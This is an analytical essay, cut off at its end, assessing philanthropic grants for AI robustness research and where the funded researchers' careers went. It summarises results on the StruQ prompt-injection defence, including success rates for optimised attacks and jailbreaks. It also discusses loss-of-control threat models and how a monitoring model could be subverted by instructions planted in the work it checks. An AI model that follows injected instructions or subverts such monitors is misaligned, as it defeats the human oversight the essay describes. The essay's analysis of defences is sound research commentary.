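StruQ worked very well against hand-written attacks. The most effective one succeeded 96% of the time on the unprotected Llama model and never on the protected one. Every hand-written attack tested succeeded less than 2% of the time on both protected models. Simpler defenses did much worse against the most effective attack. Warning the model not to obey instructions in the data only reduced the attack's success rate to 83%, and repeating the original task after the data reduced it to 39%. StruQ also had almost no effect on the quality of the models' normal answers. Llama's score on a standard test went from 67.2% to 67.6%, and Mistral's from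 80.0% to 78.7%.

The results were weaker against computer-optimised attacks. One method uses a language model to keep rewriting the hidden instruction until it works, and StruQ cut its success rate on Llama from 97% to 9%. Another uses the gradients of the model under attack to search for effective text, and StruQ cut its success rate only from 97% to 58%. These attacks need more than 100 times as much computing as hand-written ones, which would put off some attackers, but those who used the gradient method would still succeed more often than not.

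Chen and colleagues thought the optimised attacks succeeded because their hidden instructions were tailored to the developer's task, unlike those in the training examples. Early image classifiers trained against the fast gradient sign method had failed in much the same way. The researchers suggested training on tailored attacks, or redesigning the model to handle instructions and data separately from the start.

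Of the five papers, StruQ has the clearest connection to a method used by a leading AI company. Several months after its first version appeared, OpenAI researchers published the instruction hierarchy, which gives the most authority to the developer's instructions, then to the user's, and then to text from tools such as a web browser. OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues wrote that the hierarchy "can be viewed as a generalization of StruQ", but this similarity isn't evidence that OpenAI got the idea from them. OpenAI was one of StruQ's nine funders, so its staff may have known about the work. They could also have reached the same solution independently, since separating instructions from data is the standard remedy for this kind of flaw in ordinary software.

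The problem matters more for agents, which read web pages and emails and can act on what they read. StruQ covers only programs that send a model a fixed task along with data. According to the paper, it isn't suitable for open-ended chatbots, because users would not want to mark which parts of their messages are instructions. StruQ also does nothing to stop a user from persuading a model to break its developer's rules.

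Prompt injection is mainly a security problem, and a model that never treats data as instructions could still have a harmful goal of its own. But some plans for controlling such a model rely on a second model to check its work for sabotage. That check would fail if the first model put instructions in its work and the second followed them, so a reliable version of StruQ could make this kind of oversight safer.

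Safety funders still treat prompt injection as unsolved, and Florian Tramèr's project with FAR.AI includes work on it.

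## Did the funded lab heads turn toward alignment?

Open Philanthropy hoped that some of the academics it supported would take up alignment themselves, but few seem to have done so. Of seven counted, none had made alignment their main work. Three had moved to the security of language models, two still worked on robustness, and two had moved to other topics. Chatbots were drawing much of the field to language models at the time, so the grants probably had little to do with those three moves.

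### Seven careers

Fifteen people matter here: the twelve recipients of 2021, Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, who had earlier grants, and Florian Tramèr, the student behind the 2018 gift to Dan Boneh. Whether they turned toward alignment depends on what the word covers. In its 2021–22 call for projects, Open Philanthropy worried about systems that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal and might take control from people. The count below uses that definition. It puts each researcher in one of four groups, according to the main subject of their latest known work:

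- **Alignment:** preventing capable systems from pursuing goals their designers did not intend
- **Security of language models:** protecting these models from attackers, or stopping people from misusing them
- **Robustness as before:** making models cope with hostile or unfamiliar inputs, with no special focus on the security of language models
- **General machine learning or other:** everything else

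A researcher's own account of their work outweighs an employer's, and a job they have left does not count.

| Researcher | Main work around the time of the award | Latest known post and work | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Robustness of image classifiers | Left OpenAI for a venture on the economics of AI | General or other |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Datasets and reliable methods | Stanford and Anthropic; datasets, generalisation and language models (2026) | General or other |
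| Zico Kolter | Provably robust deep learning | Carnegie Mellon and OpenAI's board; prompt injection and misuse (2025) | Security of language models |
| David Wagner | Computer security, including attacks on classifiers | Berkeley; prompt injection (2024) | Security of language models |
| Florian Tramèr | Machine learning security | ETH Zurich; poisoned data, stolen models and prompt injection | Security of language models |
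| Aditi Raghunathan | Certified defences | Carnegie Mellon; failures when conditions change (2026) | Robustness |
| Cihang Xie | Adversarial training that also improves accuracy | UC Santa Cruz; computer vision and distribution shift | Robustness |

Six of the seven were 2021 recipients, and they received 59% of that year's robustness money. Still, the rate among seven people isn't a reliable estimate for all fifteen. If the other eight had all taken up alignment, they would make up more than half the group. Steinhardt is a strong candidate, but he cared about alignment before Open Philanthropy gave him a grant.

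### Mądry's move to OpenAI

Mądry's grant was by far the largest, so his career matters most in judging the funding. His biggest change of subject, from algorithms to machine learning, came before the grant. Of the 28 papers from 2018 to 2021 that Mądry lists on his homepage, 23 are about machine learning, while nearly all the earlier ones are about algorithms and related theory. He had been publishing on robustness for about three years when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant.

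Mądry had also worked with Paul Christiano, who later became an alignment researcher. The two were among the co-authors of a prize-winning 2011 paper on how to calculate the maximum flow through a network. They may never have discussed AI risk, but Mądry did not need a grant to meet someone who would later worry about it.

Aleksander Mądry's stated aims changed little at first. In 2020 he told MIT News that he wanted models people could use "safely, reliably, and in a way that they understand". In March 2023, about two years into the grant, his biography for a congressional hearing, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), still described an effort to understand machine learning "from a robustness and deployability perspective".

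Nine months later Mądry was at OpenAI, building a team called Preparedness. In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), he explained how the company divided its safety work. The Safety Systems team tried to stop people from exploiting OpenAI's own products. Superalignment worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness would deal with "bad people doing bad things with AI", whoever had built the AI.

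On that description, alignment was another team's job. But Preparedness tracked model autonomy (how far a system can act on its own) as well as persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In measuring autonomy, the team was studying one of the conditions for the loss of control that Open Philanthropy feared.

Mądry brought some of the habits of robustness research with him. He warned that careful tests can still miss something important, and that anyone who declares a risk not yet real needs a very good basis for saying so. Robustness researchers face the same problem when a defence has been tested only against weak attacks. He also remarked on how little science the subject had, and supported an audience member's proposal for a peer-reviewed conference. Karnofsky had hoped eminent academics would contribute in roughly this way, though Mądry was doing it as a company employee.

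In 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry from his safety job to research on reasoning, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The company called this a bigger role, but Palazzolo thought it looked much less prominent. Safety remained a related part of the role, according to Fortune (2025). Mądry has since left OpenAI to start a venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*.

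The grant's influence is hard to see in this history. Open Philanthropy paid for research on a subject Mądry already studied, and then a company hired him to do something else. The grant might have made the job offer more attractive by introducing him to people who cared about catastrophic risk. He did not mention the grant in his talk, but he had no particular reason to.

### Kolter on loss of control

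Kolter has spoken most openly about how his views changed. As an assistant professor he already wanted to make deep learning "safer, more robust, and more explainable", according to L4DC's *Zico Kolter*, and the engineering company Bosch paid for much of his group's research.

In a public conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in February 2025, Kolter described three dangers that he expected to become serious one after another (*Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, 2025). The first is that outsiders can already manipulate an AI system against its user, as in prompt injection. The second is that users may turn more capable systems to harmful ends, such as making biological weapons. The third is loss of control, in which the AI itself is the source of the harm. He thought people should work on all three at once, because the later dangers could do far more damage.

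His own research was mostly on the first two. He said he did little academic work on loss of control, which had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him but was becoming "much more tangible". He had once considered other people's research on it speculative but no longer did, and said "maybe I'm late to the game".

This is the most direct evidence on whether Open Philanthropy's money changed a professor's mind. Loss of control was the funder's central worry, yet more than three years after the grant, Kolter was only starting to see it as a pressing research problem. He attributed the change to the risk becoming easier to see and never mentioned the grant. But nobody asked him about it, and people can't always tell where their opinions came from.

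Shlegeris and Kolter disagreed about how soon loss of control would matter. Kolter thought that few laboratories were trying to build fully autonomous systems, and that widely available products were a bigger near-term worry than companies' internal systems. Shlegeris described an agent he had built that made him press a key before it ran each command. He argued that removing this check was the natural next step, because reviewing everything is tedious. Kolter answered that even without the check, the agent would have no access to its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If Shlegeris is right that people will steadily give up control for convenience, research on prompt injection does little about the larger danger. On Kolter's view, it is a sensible place to start, and he expected progress on the earlier dangers to make loss of control somewhat less severe.

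Kolter also doubted that anyone could tell how much a piece of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. He said people in the field were still going on "vibes", and he wanted better measurements. If he is right, funders have weak grounds for telling professors which problems to choose.

### Influence without alignment research

When OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024, it described his work as mainly about "AI safety, alignment, and the robustness of machine learning classifiers" (OpenAI, 2024). That gives alignment more prominence than he gave it himself six months later. The abstract for his 2025 conference talk, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, is closer to his own account. It covers defending against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules), making models safer during their initial training, and stopping outsiders from copying a model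 by training another on its answers.

Kolter chairs a four-member board committee that can halt or delay the release of a model it considers unsafe. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held back a release. He said its work was "not just talking about existential concerns" and included the effects of chatbots on mental health. Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

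Kolter's post may matter more for AI safety than any paper from the twelve grants, though a count of research subjects doesn't include it. But there is little reason to credit Open Philanthropy for it. Kolter knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, and he had built his reputation in robustness with funding from other sources.

Mądry and Kolter are the two borderline cases in the count. Someone could count Mądry as an alignment researcher by judging him on his time at Preparedness and treating model autonomy as the main part of that job. Kolter could also count as one for someone who trusted OpenAI's description of him over his own.

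| Group | Original count | Mądry moved | Kolter moved | Both moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Security of language models | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness as before | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| General or other | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

So the number of funded lab heads who turned toward alignment ranges from zero to two of the seven. It could be three if Raghunathan's recent papers on language models that exploit their tests are given more weight than her general interest in reliability.

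### Researchers who changed less

Schmidt's research interests have hardly changed. In 2021 the University of Washington's page *Ludwig Schmidt* listed them as "datasets, machine learning, reliable methods". SILO (2026), a seminar series in Wisconsin, lists datasets, reliable generalisation and language models. The main addition is language models, which nearly everyone in the field now studies.

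His employers have changed more. He held research roles at Anthropic before he joined Stanford, where he planned to build datasets for AI agents and for science, according to Stanford Data Science's *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt at the Causal Science Center Conference*. By May 2026 he was also a member of Anthropic's technical staff. That title covers many kinds of work, and if his work there is on alignment, he belongs in a different group.

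Schmidt's group is known for open resources such as LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images, and Terminal-Bench, a test of how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. These can help researchers study how models fail, but they also help companies build more capable models, which a funder worried about the pace of AI might not want to encourage.

On his homepage, Xie says his goal is "building human-level computer vision systems" and that he is particularly interested in keeping models accurate under distribution shift. This is an ordinary goal for a computer vision researcher and does not involve alignment. Open Philanthropy funded him again in 2023, so it was evidently willing to keep funding robustness research by someone who had not turned toward alignment.

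Raghunathan's second grant from Open Philanthropy was also for a subject she already knew, and her later work on language models grew out of the same interest in hidden failures.

Wagner and Tramèr, both security researchers, moved to language models but stayed in security. They didn't need a philanthropist to show them that language models offered a more realistic version of the problem they already worked on, because a criminal has more use for an email that tricks an AI assistant than for a picture with altered pixels.

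### The pull of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the 2021 grants ran for three years, so the chatbot boom began roughly halfway through them. A change in a lab head's research during a grant could therefore be due to the money, the boom or both.

The boom gave researchers strong reasons to move on their own. Kolter called prompt injection "the single blocker to a widespread adoption of agents" and said that companies had a clear business reason to fix it. He co-founded a company, Gray Swan, that sells this kind of protection. He expects the leading AI laboratories to make their own models robust, so Gray Swan's customers for robust models are mostly ordinary businesses, such as one that doesn't want its customer-service chatbot to write code. The laboratories pay Gray Swan to test their models for weaknesses. Other safety funders were also interested. Schmidt Sciences'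 *Zico Kolter* lists him among the recipients in its AI safety programme.

Loss of control had much less commercial appeal than prompt injection, since few customers were asking for protection against it. If several grantees had started working on it soon after 2021, that would have been better evidence of the funder's influence than a move to prompt injection. Kolter, whose account is the clearest, took up prompt injection first and loss of control late.

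A comparison with unfunded researchers could separate the two causes. Let F be the share of funded researchers who work on the safety of language models, and U the share among similar researchers without grants. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, then the effect of the grants is

$$(F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}).$$

If, hypothetically, the share rose from 10% to 60% in the funded group and from 10% to 50% in the unfunded group, the grants would have added 10 percentage points. The other 40 points of the funded group's rise would have come from changes that affected both groups, so looking only at the funded group would overstate the grants' effect.

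### Who counts as unfunded?

The unfunded group is hard to find because several of the obvious candidates later received funding. These candidates are academics who were well known for work on adversarial attacks before 2021 and were not among the twelve recipients, such as Tom Goldstein of Maryland and Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA. Open Philanthropy went on to fund Goldstein, and UCLA Sec Lab's *Thanks, Coefficient Giving, for supporting our research on trustworthy Agents!* names Hsieh as one of three researchers in a project that the same funder later supported. Matthias Bethge and Chaowei Xiao also received their own robustness grants within a year or two.

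These researchers are still a useful comparison for the years before their grants. Hsieh is the most interesting because he has also taken up the safety of AI agents, without a 2021 award. This makes it more likely that the twelve would have moved toward language models without their awards. However, he might have chosen the subject partly because a safety funder was paying for it. A funder can also influence people who only hope for a grant, and comparing recipients with non-recipients would hide that influence.

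A narrower comparison includes only people who worked on the same robustness paper. In 2020 Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Boneh's gift had already supported Tramèr's research, and Brendel and Mądry received grants the next year. Carlini, who worked at Google, received none of these awards. He later spoke to alignment researchers about what they could learn from his field's failures, so a leading robustness researcher could become involved with alignment without a grant.

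One person is far too few to estimate a rate, and Carlini may be unusual. He had a well-paid job and could follow his curiosity, whereas a new professor might have needed outside money to try an unfashionable subject. He also worked closely with grant recipients. If they got him interested in safety, or he got them interested, then the money influenced people beyond those who received it, and even a much larger comparison would tend to understate its effect.

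## How much research would have happened without the philanthropic money?

Much of the research would probably have happened anyway, at least in the established laboratories. By 2021 the US government had budgeted several times as much for robustness as Open Philanthropy was giving, and at least two of that year's twelve grantees already had public money for closely related work. The twelve grants could pay for about 48 student-years of doctoral research. They added 39 student-years if other funders would have covered 20% of that work, and 10 if other funders would have covered 80%. The grants could still have been worthwhile if they led people to study something more useful.

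### A military programme on the same subject

In February 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) illustrated the danger with an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The sign was much like the one Song and her colleagues had made.

The programme's aims were close to those of academic robustness research. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences worked only against particular attacks and were usually tested with simple measures that might have little to do with security. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests. The programme's researchers built a public platform for testing defences and a collection of sample defences representing common approaches.

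DARPA's basic research budget document, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), lists $6.1 million for GARD in the 2019 fiscal year and a request for $17.2 million in 2020. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. The amounts for 2019, 2020 and 2024 total $33.3 million, about six times Open Philanthropy's 2021 robustness round. These are planned amounts, so actual spending may have differed.

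Some of the money went to companies. For instance, Intel led a four-year project with Georgia Tech. Universities also received large awards directly, including three in HigherGov, a database of government awards:

| Institution | DARPA award | Period |
|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | $4,859,695 | January 2020 to May 2024 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $3,088,765 | About December 2019 to February 2024 |
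| University of Maryland | $3,077,884 | December 2019 to May 2024 |

DARPA's three awards total $11.0 million, about twice Open Philanthropy's 2021 round. Federal agencies pay more overhead than philanthropies do, so the gap in money reaching researchers is smaller. If overhead took 29 cents of each dollar from DARPA, as it does on average at MIT, the research groups would have received about $7.8 million from DARPA, compared with about $4.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Neither Maryland nor the Toyota institute had a grantee in the 2021 round, so academic robustness research did not depend on one philanthropist.

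DARPA also funded research on distribution shift. Its Assured Autonomy programme aimed to guarantee the safety of autonomous systems that learn, partly by building monitors to detect when conditions no longer match the training data. In the equivalent budget document for applied research, DARPA listed $15.7 million for it in 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and requested $25.6 million for 2020. The agency also planned to start work in 2019 on AI that could handle "unknown unknowns", the phrase Dietterich had used for his 2015 project.

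### The National Science Foundation's centre

In October 2018 the National Science Foundation announced a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Patrick McDaniel of Penn State. The $9.98 million award was the largest of 225 in a $78.2 million round of cybersecurity funding, according to Campus Technology's *NSF Invests in Cybersecurity Research* (2018). The money was to support six universities for five years. The centre's three aims were to defend trained models from adversarial inputs, find rigorous measures of robustness, and counter the abuse of generative models (infoDOCKET, 2018).

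Three of the centre's members also received money from Open Philanthropy. They are Percy Liang and Dan Boneh of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley, all listed as members in UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Liang's Open Philanthropy grant overlapped with the centre for almost three years, and Song's probably overlapped with its last two years.

An equal split among the six universities would have given each about $333,000 a year, almost exactly the size of Liang's grant and three times the size of Song's. The centre may have divided the money unequally, and Boneh and Liang had to share Stanford's part. Still, neither Liang nor Song needed a safety funder to study adversarial examples.

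### Which of the 2021 grantees had other money?

The evidence of overlap is firm for two of the twelve grantees and weaker for three others.

| Grantee | Other source of money | Did it overlap with the 2021 grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn Song | National Science Foundation centre | Yes |
| Wieland Brendel | German Research Foundation, from 2020 | Yes |
| David Wagner | National Science Foundation, OpenAI, Google, IBM and others | Probably, but the evidence is a 2024 paper |
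| Zico Kolter | Bosch | Probably, but the dates are uncertain |
| Robin Jia | DARPA's award to his university | Unknown |

Song and Brendel received $920,000 from Open Philanthropy, or 17% of the round. Adding Wagner and Kolter raises the share to 29%. It is uncertain whether Jia should be counted, because HigherGov does not name the researchers who worked on the Southern California award. The overlap with other grants was probably larger than these figures, since professors at leading departments often hold several grants at once.

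In Germany, several public sources funded Brendel's work, as the acknowledgements in his 2022 paper show. Companies also supported robustness research by giving money to professors and employing their own researchers. Google researchers, for example, helped develop algorithms for GARD.

Overlapping grants don't prove that the philanthropic money was redundant. A professor with two grants might use one for work the other would have covered and save the difference for later. A professor whose federal grants are tied to particular projects might instead use the philanthropic money for an idea that fits none of them. Finding out which happened would require the professor's accounts and plans.

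### What a grant could buy

Liang's grant is the best basis for estimating costs. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 for his research and about three graduate students over four years. That is roughly 12 student-years at about $111,000 each.

This rate covers some of Liang's own time as well as the students' costs, so it overstates the cost of adding one student to a laboratory. It is about twice a doctoral stipend at MIT, partly because a grant may also have to cover tuition, travel and equipment. At Liang's rate, the standard award of $330,000 in 2021 would support one student for three years, although it seemed enough for two when counting only stipends.

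At the same rate, the whole 2021 round of $5,374,413 would fund about 48 student-years, or roughly ten doctorates of about five years each. Student-years make grants of different sizes easier to compare, but not all the money went to doctoral students. Raghunathan's grant, for example, supported her as a postdoctoral researcher.

A later award suggests a lower cost per student-year. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two students in Cihang Xie's laboratory. If the money covered one year, each student-year cost $57,000, and the 2021 round could have paid for about 94 at that rate. If it covered a longer period, the cost was lower still. The estimate of 48 student-years is therefore cautious, though the $57,000 rate leaves out the lab head's time.

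### How much did the money add?

Let G be the size of a grant and s the share of the research that other money would have covered. The research the grant added, measured in dollars, is

$$A = G(1-s).$$

All of the research is additional if s is 0, and none of it is if s is 1, because the grant then only replaced other money. The table applies the formula to the whole 2021 round, using Liang's rate.

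| Share other money would have covered | Research added | Student-years added | Cost of each added student-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.30 million | 39 | $139,000 |
| 50% | $2.69 million | 24 | $223,000 |
| 80% | $1.07 million | 10 | $557,000 |

The last column matters most to a funder. If 80% of the research would have happened anyway, Open Philanthropy paid five times the ordinary price for each year of extra research, and the whole round added the equivalent of about two doctorates.

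The right value of s depends on whether the question is about one laboratory or the whole field. If Song took Open Philanthropy's money instead of applying for a federal grant, her group would do no more research than it would have with the grant, but the agency would give that money to somebody else. If the money came from GARD, it would probably pay for robustness research at another university, so the field would still grow. If it came from the National Science Foundation's general cybersecurity budget, it might go to cryptography or network security, which would do little for AI safety.

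A philanthropic grant can also attract other money, for example if a group uses it to get early results that help win a public award. If a $330,000 grant led to an extra $165,000 from elsewhere, s would be −0.5 and the grant would have added $495,000 of research. But if the public agency's budget is fixed, another applicant loses that $165,000, so the field gains less than the laboratory does.

### New and established lab heads

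Other funders would probably have paid for a smaller share of this research in new professors' labs than in well-known professors' labs. A well-known professor can apply to many funders and has a record that reviewers trust. If one application fails, the professor can often move a student onto another grant. A new professor with a single grant is less able to do this and may have to admit fewer students.

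Large public awards also favour teams that can promise a lot of work. DARPA's award to Maryland was about $700,000 a year, six times the standard philanthropic award of 2021. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* describes a team of computing experts. A new PhD graduate could join such a team but would be unlikely to lead it, and the leader would have a large say in the research.

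Seven of the twelve grantees were early-career or postdoctoral researchers, and they received $2.65 million. The other five were professors, who received $2.72 million. As a hypothetical example, if other money would have covered 30% of the early-career group's research and 70% of the professors', the grants would have added about 17 student-years in the first group and about 7 in the second.

Career stage is only a rough guide, because some public programmes, like the one that funded Brendel's group, are reserved for young researchers. DARPA budgeted $17 million a year for its Young Faculty Award from 2018 to 2020, across many sciences including machine learning. The award was field-building for a different cause, since the agency hoped recipients would "focus a significant portion of their careers" on defence and national security. A young professor who turned to DARPA because they lacked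 philanthropic money might have done just as much research, but for military sponsors and on military questions.

Open Philanthropy doubted that most of the projects in the 2015 competition could have found money elsewhere, which suggests that less than 50% of that research would have happened without philanthropic money. But that was before GARD and the National Science Foundation's centre existed. By 2021 adversarial robustness had become well funded, and it seems reasonable to estimate that 50% to 80% of the senior professors' research would have happened anyway. The share may have been well below 50% for people who had not yet set up their own laboratories. These estimates are judgements based on the funding available, and nobody has measured either share.

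### The price of a new topic

A grant that adds little research can still change what researchers study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to change scientists' topics. It uses data on how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, offered money for particular topics.

The method relies on scientists' decisions to apply. Scientists will apply to a call for proposals far from their usual work only if the possible reward justifies the trouble of changing topic. Comparing the money on offer with how far applicants were willing to move therefore gives an estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. Myers's model also accounts for competition, since a generous call may attract more applicants and reduce each one's chance of winning.

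Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took an estimated fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures come from the abstract of a 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The abstract of the published version gives no dollar amount but still concludes that the costs of switching are large.

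Myers also asked whether paying scientists to change topic was worth the cost, which meant separating the effect of a grant from the quality of the person who won it. He explains in an appendix that panels of experts, each covering one scientific area, review applications, while institutes for different diseases decide what to fund, so similar proposals can go before the same reviewers but compete for different budgets. He used these groupings to build comparisons.

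In the working paper, directed research seemed to have about the same costs and benefits as undirected research. In the published version, Myers found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost. This is encouraging for a funder that wants to recruit excellent people to a new subject. But the most productive scientists are also likely to find other funding most easily, so recruiting them improves the research but could reduce how much of it would not have happened otherwise.

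Taken literally, Myers's figures suggest that most of the 2021 grants were far too small to change a typical scientist's direction. The standard award was about $110,000 a year, a ninth of the extra $1 million. The fourfold ratio may be a better guide for machine learning than the dollar amount, because medical laboratories have different costs. By that ratio, someone who would accept $110,000 a year for familiar work would want $440,000 for a slightly different topic. Mądry received about $477,000 a year, but Open Philanthropy did not publicly ask him to change topic.

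Machine learning researchers would probably change topic for less money than Myers's scientists. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, samples and specialist staff, whereas a machine learning researcher can often use the same computers and much of the same software. Myers's scientists also had to enter a competition they might lose, and the promised money had to make up for that risk. Liang's planning grant paid for the time he spent discussing the larger award.

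The price also varies from person to person. A funder that knows researchers well can look for those who already want to move and would do so for less than average. But switching from studying image classifiers to studying the risk of losing control of AI may be a much bigger step than one standard deviation. Myers's study therefore isn't enough to set a price for alignment research, but it is a reason to doubt that a modest grant will change the direction of a professor who isn't already interested.

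His study estimates what it takes to attract scientists to a topic. It doesn't measure crowding out either, because it doesn't estimate what those scientists would have done without a particular grant.

### The case for flexible money

The best argument for the grants is that they could pay for changes of topic that public programmes would not. To see how much this might be worth, let w be the value for AI safety of the research a grant pays for. Let v be the value of the same amount of research on the topic those people would otherwise have studied. Since other money would have paid for a share s of that research, the gain is

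$$w - sv.$$

If the topic stays the same, w equals v and the gain is v(1 − s), which is 0.2 when s is 80% and v is 1. But if the new topic is three times as valuable, the gain is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, eleven times as much. Even if only a quarter of the research moved to the better topic, w would be 1.5 and the gain 0.7, more than three times the gain with no change of topic. When other money is plentiful, a funder should therefore care more about what people study than about how many students it supports.

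Public grants are often poorly suited to an unplanned change of this kind. GARD paid in stages for work that served the programme's aims. According to HigherGov, DARPA first committed only $174,000 to the Toyota institute, with a base period of one year, and added the rest later. Maryland's award began with $186,000 and grew in the same way. Staged funding lets an agency stop paying for disappointing work, but it also gives researchers little reason to pursue a different goal, because their next payment depends on progress toward the original one.

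Open Philanthropy committed to funding Liang for four years and deliberately left his topics open. One of them, robustness to adversarial attacks, matched the first aim of the National Science Foundation's centre almost exactly. Another, describing goals to a system in ordinary language, did not fit any of the centre's three aims. If Liang used public money for the robustness work and philanthropic money for the language work, the overlap between his grants would have been an advantage. In that case, without the philanthropic money, other funding could have covered a large share of his laboratory's work as a whole but almost none of the new language project.

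Philanthropic money can also arrive sooner than federal money. About four months passed between Liang's planning grant and the start of his full grant. DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, and Maryland's award started ten months later. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a national competition involves reviewing many applicants and Open Philanthropy may have been talking to Liang before the planning grant. But a few months can matter to a student choosing a thesis topic, and a small grant may let the student try something before having results to show a federal reviewer.

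However, this freedom also lets researchers carry on as before. The targeted calls in Myers's study attracted people to new topics by offering money only for those topics. A flexible grant will change someone's research only if they already want to change it, or if talking to the funder persuades them. The argument is therefore strongest for a young researcher who wants to work on a neglected safety problem and can't find anyone else to pay for it, and weakest for an established professor who uses the money to continue studying adversarial robustness, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation were already funding.

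## Did the grants subsidise ordinary machine learning, or steer academics?

Some of the money supported ordinary machine learning. Ludwig Schmidt's group thanked Open Philanthropy in papers about why some image models perform well in new conditions, and later in papers about better training data for general-purpose models. There is less evidence that rich donors steered university research toward their own view of AI risk. The grants to lab heads were small and let them choose their topics, though the funders had more influence through fellowships and later calls for proposals.

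### Which robustness tests track capability?

Companies already spend heavily to make models more capable. If that alone makes models more robust, a safety funder has little reason to pay for robustness research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely models' scores on safety tests correlate with their general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, a former Open Philanthropy fellow, came up with the idea for the study.

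They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 scores into one, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variation in the results. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet instead.

They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety test, using Spearman's correlation. For n models with no ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

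$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
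|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that fooled an earlier classifier | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| GCG | Computer-optimised text that draws out harmful answers | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
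| PGD | A many-step attack on the pixels of a photograph | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |

More capable models did better on difficult photographs and trick questions, but no better against jailbreaks or attacks that alter an image's pixels. Hendrycks and Basart had helped create ImageNet-A with Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, so they were criticising their own earlier work. They suggested that fixed collections of hard examples are more open to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. That explanation fits the pixel attack better than the jailbreaks, because researchers had also prepared the jailbreaks in advance, on other models.

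On this evidence, the criticism does not apply to most of the 2021 round. Of the twelve recipients, those known for studying deliberate attacks received about 63% of the money. The other 37% went to Schmidt, Brendel, Santurkar and Jia, whose subjects were closer to the tests that tracked capability. The division is rough. For example, the larger group includes Cihang Xie, although his best-known method made classifiers more accurate on ordinary photographs.

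Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation with capability doesn't make research useful. Resistance to tiny changes in pixels, for example, could be independent of capability and still be irrelevant to alignment.

The choice of measurement can matter as much as the topic. Percy Liang planned to work on making models estimate how likely they are to be wrong. Researchers often grade such estimates with the Brier score, on which lower is better. In simplified form, it is the sum of two parts:

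$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\big].$$

Here c is the model's stated confidence and a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first part measures how far the confidence is off, and the second mostly reflects how often the model is right. A model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always says 99% and is right 95% of the time scores about 0.002 + 0.048 = 0.05, which is much better, although its confidence is off by four points. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first part had a correlation of 20.1%. A laboratory that reported only the Brier score could therefore appear to have made progress on Liang's problem when it had just built a more accurate model.

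Moving the money from robustness to alignment would not have avoided this problem. Scores on two common tests of how well chat models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability, and around half of the safety tests in the study were closely correlated with it. But those two tests measure whether users like a model's answers, which is very different from whether a capable system secretly pursues the wrong goal.

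### How well has the result held up?

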